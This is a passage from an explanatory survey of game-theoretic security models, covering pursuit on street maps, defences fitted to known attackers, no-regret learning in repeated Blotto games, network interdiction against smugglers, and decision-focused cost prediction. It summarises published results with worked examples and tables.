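On a network of 10,000 nodes, NAL couldn't run, and TSO did better than PSRO. That network has far too many routes to calculate the duality gap, so this result shows that TSO can train at that scale but not how close it comes to equilibrium.

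### Pursuit with an exact opponent

Lu and colleagues provide a rare test against optimal play on real street maps. Their game has no exits, and the officers have to catch the fugitive within 128 steps. Both sides can see everyone's position. Two officers succeed as soon as one is next to the fugitive.

They compute optimal play by working backwards:

1. Label every position where the officers have already succeeded with a 0.
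2. Find each position where the officers have a single move that leads to a labelled position whatever the fugitive does at the same time. Label it with the number of steps the officers need.
3. Continue until no more positions qualify.

If every position gets a label, the officers can always catch the fugitive, and neither side needs to randomise. The labels then give each side an optimal strategy. The officers move to minimise the remaining time, and the fugitive moves to maximise it.

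The number of positions limits the method. With two officers and one fugitive on 500 nodes, there are 500³ = 125 million positions, and a third officer would raise this to 62.5 billion.

The optimal officers caught the optimal fugitive every time on all ten test maps. The table shows how often learned officers, trained on other maps, caught the same fugitive. It also shows how they did against a fugitive trained specifically to escape them, and how a simple rule did that sends the officers along the shortest path toward the fugitive:

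| Map | Learned officers, optimal fugitive | Learned officers, specially trained fugitive | Shortest-path rule, optimal fugitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 grid | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Scotland Yard board game | 99% | 100% | 17% |
| Downtown map | 99% | 99% | 17% |
| Times Square | 98% | 95% | 14% |
| Eiffel Tower | 97% | 98% | 81% |
| Big Ben | 91% | 94% | 13% |
| Sydney Opera House | 74% | 80% | 13% |
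| Sagrada Familia | 66% | 76% | 4% |
| Hollywood Walk of Fame | 62% | 67% | 2% |
| The Bund | 60% | 56% | 13% |

The learned officers caught the optimal fugitive 85% of the time on average, compared with 27% for the simple rule. But on four maps where optimal officers would never let the fugitive escape, the learned officers did so at least a quarter of the time.

The choice of opponent makes a large difference here too. The learned officers succeeded in every game on every map against a learned fugitive. Testing them only against that opponent would have made them look perfect, even around the Bund in Shanghai, where the optimal fugitive escaped 40% of the time.

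A specially trained opponent wasn't a reliable substitute for an optimal one. On the Sagrada Familia map, the specially trained fugitive escaped 24% of the time and the optimal one 34%. Lu and colleagues found such opponents hard to train and reported each one's best result from 20,000 games.

The optimal fugitive isn't necessarily the learned officers' worst case, because equilibrium play may not fully exploit their mistakes. The specially trained fugitive did slightly better than the optimal one around the Bund and Times Square, so the officers' worst-case success rate around the Bund may be below 60%.

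Against optimal officers, the learned fugitive survived between 3% and 23% fewer steps than the optimal fugitive. This was closer to optimal play than the learned officers came on the hardest maps, though their performance was measured differently.

### Defences fitted to known attackers

*Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag*, mentioned earlier, trains a defence against a small, known set of attackers. A team of attackers tries to reach flags on a graph, and a team of defenders tries to intercept them. In the street-map games, attackers score by coming within one edge of a flag, and a defender removes an attacker by coming within one edge of it. Attackers leave the game after scoring, and defenders leave after removing an attacker. The payoff is the number of times the attackers score.

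The defenders follow a fixed heuristic, either chasing the nearest attacker or patrolling well-connected nodes near the flags. The planner can't change these rules, but it can hide parts of the map from each defender before the game begins. A defender who sees only one side of the map may guard that side instead of chasing the same attacker as a teammate.

A neural network trained with PPO chooses what to hide. At each step it removes one node from one defender's map or stops, and a mask prevents it from making the map unusable. Its reward is higher when the attackers score less. In a double-oracle loop, the network learns the best map for each defender against the attackers' current mixture, and the attackers then choose the best reply from three heuristics.

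The three attacking heuristics take the shortest path to a flag, take a path that avoids defenders, or look five steps ahead and weigh up both. In ten random starting arrangements for each row, the attackers scored this many times on average, out of a possible two:

| Defenders' rule | Street map | Full view | Random parts hidden | Learned choice of what to hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chase | 100 nodes | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
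| Patrol | 100 nodes | 1.30 | 1.28 | 0.60 |
| Patrol | 200 nodes | 1.40 | 1.49 | 0.65 |

Hiding the nodes the learned planner chose clearly helped, but hiding random nodes didn't, so the improvement comes from the choice of nodes and not from limited vision itself. In some arrangements the planner found no improvement, and the researchers couldn't always tell whether one existed.

One game on the 200-node map shows how specialised these defences can be. With a full view, the patrolling defenders let both attackers score. The planner then twice found a defence that stopped the current attackers completely, but each time the attackers scored again when another heuristic entered the mixture. After the third heuristic appeared, the planner needed more than one attempt to bring the score back to zero.

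Each new heuristic immediately became the attackers' most common choice. The researchers tentatively suggest, from this one game, that the defences may have been highly specialised to the attackers they had already faced. A smaller example on a 12-node grid shows the same pattern. The first learned defence stopped the attacker that avoids defenders but not the one that takes the shortest path, and a later defence did the reverse. Mixing the two let the attacker score half the time, until the planner found defences that stopped both.

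The final score of zero in these two games is the best possible, so no defence could do better against the three heuristics. The researchers therefore call such a result a true equilibrium, provided that their simulations are accurate. But it is an equilibrium of a game in which attackers can choose only those three heuristics. Every "new" attacker came from the same set, and the researchers didn't test the finished defences against any others.

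## What if the opponent or the network is not known in advance?

The capture-the-flag defences were trained against three known attackers, and no training set can include an opponent that nobody has thought of. If the same contest is repeated many times, the defender can instead start with no model of the attacker and learn during play.

### Regret as a benchmark

Regret, the measure used earlier for self-play, is also the usual benchmark here. In the game with one guard and two nodes worth 2 and 1, suppose the attacker hits the richer node in 70 of 100 rounds and the poorer node in the other 30. Always guarding the richer node would have lost 30, and always guarding the poorer one 140. A defender who lost 45 has a regret of 15 against the best fixed plan, or 0.15 per round.

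A *no-regret* learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks toward zero or below, whatever the opponent does. In the long run, it loses no more than 2/3 per round on average, the value of the game, because at least one of the two fixed plans stays within that limit against any mix of attacks. It can lose less against a predictable attacker. The equilibrium strategy would lose about 67 in these 100 rounds, but a no-regret learner's losses would fall toward 30 per 100 rounds if the attacker kept the same habits.

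The best fixed plan can be a weak standard, though. If the attacker alternates between the two nodes, a defender who always guards the richer one loses 50 in 100 rounds. Any defender who lost 50 would have zero regret, even though noticing the pattern would have prevented every loss.

### Sampling allocations without listing them

A classic no-regret method, *randomised weighted majority*, chooses each plan with probability proportional to β raised to the power of that plan's total past loss, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.9, and the defender would have lost 3 so far by guarding the richer node and 10 by guarding the poorer one, it guards the richer node with probability 68%.

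With N plans, the regret after T rounds is at most a constant times √(T log N), multiplied by the largest possible loss in a round. Because the bound depends on N only through its logarithm, going from 1,001 allocations to 4.3 trillion only about doubles it.

The difficulty is computational, since 4.3 trillion weights are too many to store. *Sampling Equilibria* (Beaglehole, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) avoids storing them by using the fact that losses in Blotto add up over nodes. The weight of an allocation is therefore a product of one weight per node, and dynamic programming can sum these products without listing the allocations.

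Suppose a defender has two units and three nodes, and β is 1/2. At each node, placing nothing would have lost 2 so far, and placing one or two units would have lost nothing. An empty node then has a weight of 1/4 and a guarded one has a weight of 1. The program first adds up the weights of all the ways to fill the last two nodes:

| Units on the first node | Its weight | Total weight of the ways to place the rest | Product | Probability |
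|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 3/2 | 3/8 | 40% |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 53% |
| 2 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 7% |

It draws the first node's amount from these probabilities, then does the same for the second node with the remaining units, and so on for the other nodes. This draws each allocation with exactly the right probability. For 100 units and ten nodes, filling in the table of totals takes on the order of 100,000 steps.

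When there are far more units than nodes, Beaglehole and colleagues save time but lose accuracy by replacing the exact totals with approximate ones. If two such learners play each other to find an equilibrium, halving the permitted error multiplies the bound on the running time by 64, compared with four when the totals are exact.

The shortcut of starting from any allocation and repeatedly changing a few nodes at random worked poorly in simulations, even in small Blotto games. A side with ten more units than its opponent on ten nodes can win them all by placing one more unit than the opponent on each, but a method that changes only a few nodes at a time struggles to find that allocation because it requires coordinating all ten.

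### Seeing less after each round

To use weighted majority, the defender must calculate the loss from each amount of resources it could have placed at each node, so it has to see the opponent's whole allocation after each round. Vu, Loiseau and colleagues (2019), in *Path Planning Problems with Side Observations*, study a learner who sees only its own result at each node. The nodes' values may also change from round to round, and the learner doesn't know them in advance.

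The learner can still deduce how many of the allocations it did not try would have turned out. If five units won a node, six would have won it too, and if five lost, four would also have lost. A tie reveals the opponent's exact amount, and therefore the result of every other choice at that node.

The algorithm corrects for results it does not observe. If it had a one-in-four chance of observing the loss from a particular choice, it multiplies that loss by about four when it observes it and counts it as zero otherwise. A small constant added to the probability keeps rare observations from producing enormous estimates. The algorithm then samples a path through a layered graph, much as above.

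Maiti, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Near-Optimal Algorithm for Online Shortest Paths in Directed Acyclic Graphs*, go further and let the learner see only its total loss. Their algorithm works on any directed acyclic graph, and they prove no algorithm can have a much better regret bound on all such graphs. Vu (2020), in *Models and Solutions of Strategic Resource Allocation Problems*, treats repeated Blotto as a path problem under all three kinds of feedback.

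Here is what the bounds amount to for 100 units on ten nodes with a total value of 1. The last column gives the number of rounds before the bound on average regret falls to 0.1, or a tenth of the total value:

| What the defender sees | Regret bound after T rounds | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent's allocation | √(29T) | 2,900 |
| Its own result at each node | √(294,000T) | 29 million |
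| Only its total loss | √(1,200,000T) | 120 million |

These figures are only rough because they leave out constants and some logarithmic factors. They are also worst-case limits, and the last row comes from a bound for general graphs that may be loose for Blotto. Still, a security service that moves its guards once a day would need about eight years even in the first case. The guarantees are far more useful for automated contests, such as repeated bidding for radio spectrum, one of the applications Vu and colleagues have in mind.

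An opponent who knows the learning rule may also try to manipulate the learner. In a zero-sum game this can't keep the learner below the value of the game for long, but it may benefit the opponent in other games. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) gives a learning rule for players with budgets that limits such an opponent's total gain over T rounds to a Stackelberg benchmark per round plus a term that grows only as √T. The rule also keeps regret low when the opponent switches between mixed strategies at times the learner doesn't know.

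### Learning the roads by watching the smuggler

An interdictor may not know the network either. Ketkov and Prokopyev (2018), in *On Greedy and Strategic Evaders in Sequential Interdiction Settings with Incomplete Information*, build on a model by Borrero and colleagues in which the interdictor discovers roads by watching an evader. If the interdictor is the police and the evader a smuggler, the police are the defender. In each round:

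1. The police block a limited number of the roads they know about.
2. The smuggler, who knows the whole network, sees the blocks and chooses an open route.
3. The police learn which roads the smuggler used and what they cost.

Regret has a different benchmark here. It compares the police with an interdictor who knew every road from the start.

One simple policy is to choose the best roads to block each time, based on the known part of the network. If the smuggler always takes the shortest open route, this policy eventually does as well as an interdictor who knows the whole network, so its total regret is finite. The police can tell when this has happened because the smuggler stops using roads that are new to them.

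A smuggler who thinks ahead can delay this. Suppose the police can block two roads and know of none at first. The roads from s to a, from a to b and from b to t each cost 1. The roads from a to t and from s to b cost 3 each, and a direct road from s to t costs 10. After the first trip, the police know a single route, so all the roads on it look equally good to block. Suppose they block its first and last roads.

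| Smuggler | First trip | Roads then blocked | Second trip | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the shortest route | s, a, b, t for 3 | s to a, b to t | Direct road for 10 | 13 |
| Thinks ahead | s, a, t for 4 | s to a, a to t | s, b, t for 4 | 8 |

The shortest route shares a road with each of the other two short routes, so using it first reveals a road on each of them to the police. Ketkov and Prokopyev prove that, under a mild assumption, a smuggler facing police who start with no information should do one of two things over two rounds: take the shortest route each time, or use two different routes that each share roads with the overall shortest one.

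Finding the smuggler's best plan is NP-hard even for two rounds, so the smuggler uses a heuristic in longer contests. This heuristic consistently beat taking the shortest route on several classes of artificial networks, even when the police's observations were noisy. However, the smuggler has a large advantage in these tests because it knows the whole network and plans against police who never suspect that it is hiding anything.

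In this model, the smuggler can't benefit from hidden roads forever. If it uses only roads the police already know, its trip costs at least as much as it would against police who knew every road, because the police have chosen the best blocks for the known roads and extra roads could only give the smuggler more options. Every cheaper trip must therefore reveal at least one new road. The example has six roads, so the smuggler can make at most six trips for less than 10.

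### Evaders who choose imperfectly

Most interdiction models assume that the evader always finds the best route. Mai, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Stackelberg Network Interdiction against a Boundedly Rational Adversary*, assume instead that better routes are only more likely. The defender announces the probability of guarding each critical node, and the attacker then takes a route with total utility U with probability proportional to

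exp(U/μ),

where μ measures how erratic the attacker is. If two routes have utilities of −2 and −3, the attacker takes the better one 73% of the time when μ is 1, and 99% of the time when μ is 0.2. As μ approaches zero, the attacker becomes perfectly rational.

The best defence can be very different if the attacker makes mistakes. In the earlier example of a defender who benefits from revealing its odds, the best announcement left the attacker with only a tiny preference for the richer node, which matters a third as much to the defender as the poorer one. An imperfect attacker who is almost indifferent will choose each node about half the time, which more than triples the defender's expected loss, from just over 1/3 to about 1.17.

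If μ is 0.5, the defender should guard the richer node only about 38% of the time, and would lose about 0.70. Against a perfectly rational attacker, the defender would lose 0.62 with this safer plan instead of 1/3, so the defender needs some idea of how rational the attacker is.

On a large network, the defender's expected payoff depends on too many routes to list. Mai and colleagues work backwards from the destination, calculating the total weight of all the routes that continue from each node. The totals in repeated Blotto use the same idea. The payoff for any defence is then quick to calculate, so a program can improve the defence step by step.

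The program may get stuck on a defence that no small change improves, even though a better one exists. To avoid this, Mai and colleagues first solve a simpler problem that counts only routes through exactly one critical node. In this simpler problem, any defence that small changes can't improve is optimal if utilities and rewards change linearly with the level of protection.

How well that solution does on the real network depends on the routes it ignores. Let β₁ be the largest possible ratio, at any critical node, between the weight of routes that also pass through other critical nodes and the weight of routes that don't. Let β₂ be the same ratio for the network as a whole. If the defender's rewards are never negative, the solution achieves at least

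1 / ((1 + β₁)(1 + β₂))

of the best possible payoff. With both ratios at 0.1, that is 83%, and with both at 1, it is 25%. If some rewards are negative, the guarantee is weaker and can become useless. It is therefore most valuable when critical nodes are far apart and few attackers would visit more than one.

The experiments don't test that situation. Mai and colleagues used random networks of 20 to 100 nodes in which 80% of the nodes were critical and most possible edges were present, so many routes would have passed through several critical nodes. Starting from the simpler problem gave the highest average score. Improving a defence directly reached 94% to almost 100% of that score, and estimating the payoff from 1,000 sampled routes reached 93% to 97%. The true optimum was unknown. The simulated attackers followed the same choice model that the defender assumed, so the results don't show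 how well the method would do against real people.

### Evaders who predict the costs

An evader may also choose a bad route because it doesn't know the cost of each road. In the checkpoint game of Hartmann and Naghizadeh, the smugglers predict these costs with a model trained on past data. The government, which is the interdictor and defender, knows both the true costs and the smugglers' predictions. The smugglers see the checkpoints and know how much delay each one adds.

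*Decision-focused learning* trains the model to predict costs that lead to good routes, rather than costs that are as accurate as possible. An error in a predicted cost therefore matters only if it changes the choice of route. This often works better than training for accuracy when the model is too simple to predict every cost well, but it can fail once an interdictor responds.

Hartmann and Naghizadeh show why with an example of two paths whose costs depend on one observed number, w. We add 10 to both costs to keep them positive, which doesn't affect any choice, so the first path costs 10 + w and the second costs 10 − w. The interdictor can add a delay of 3 to one path and chooses the one that is actually cheaper.

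Suppose the model has learned costs of 10 + 0.6w and 10 − 0.6w. It always ranks the two paths correctly before interdiction, so decision-focused training finds nothing to correct. When w is 2, this happens:

| | First path | Second path | Cheaper path |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 12 | 8 | Second |
| Predicted cost | 11.2 | 8.8 | Second |
| True cost after the delay | 12 | 11 | Second |
| Predicted cost after the delay | 11.2 | 11.8 | First |

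The evader switches to the first path, for a total of 12 instead of 11. It makes the same kind of mistake whenever w is between 1.5 and 2.5, or between −2.5 and −1.5. The model learned which path was shorter but not by how much, and the difference matters once one path has a delay.

The proposed fix is to include interdictions in the training examples. The model then does well only if it learns the correct difference between the two costs, 2w. It still doesn't have to learn the costs themselves, since predictions of 10 + 1.5w and 10 − 0.5w would lead to the right choice every time.

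Hartmann and Naghizadeh tested two versions of this repair, one with random interdictions and one with the interdictions that would do most damage under the true costs. They used a 5 × 5 grid with 40 edges and the road network of Anaheim, California, with 914. The interdictor could delay five edges. The costs were artificial on both networks, and a higher "degree" means a more complicated relationship between the observed data and the costs. They measured how much more the evader paid than it would have on the best route, as a percentage. The table compares each decision-focused method with ordinary training for accurate costs, in percentage points:

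| Test with an interdictor | No interdictions in training | Random interdictions | Most damaging interdictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, degree 8 | 13 worse | 3 better | 6 better |
| Anaheim, degree 10 | More than 5 worse | More than 5 worse | More than 5 worse |
| Anaheim, degree 12 | 100 better | 110 better | 150 better |

The first row fits the two-path example well. Every decision-focused run on this grid beat every run of ordinary training when there was no interdictor. With an interdictor, the standard decision-focused method did worse than ordinary training, while both repaired versions did better. On an easier grid problem, of degree 3, the methods had similar averages, but the standard decision-focused method varied much more from run to run.

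The Anaheim results are less consistent. At degree 10, ordinary training performed best against an interdictor, and neither repair changed that. At degree 12, even the unrepaired method did far better than ordinary training. Hartmann and Naghizadeh conclude that their method restores the advantage of decision-focused learning, but that is too strong for degree 10. Each result also comes from only five runs.

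Training on the most damaging interdictions helped most on the larger network at degree 12, probably because five random edges out of 914 rarely include the most important ones. Producing these examples takes a lot of computation, since each one requires solving an NP-hard interdiction problem. Hartmann and Naghizadeh therefore recommend random interdictions as the default and the most damaging ones for large networks with small interdiction budgets.
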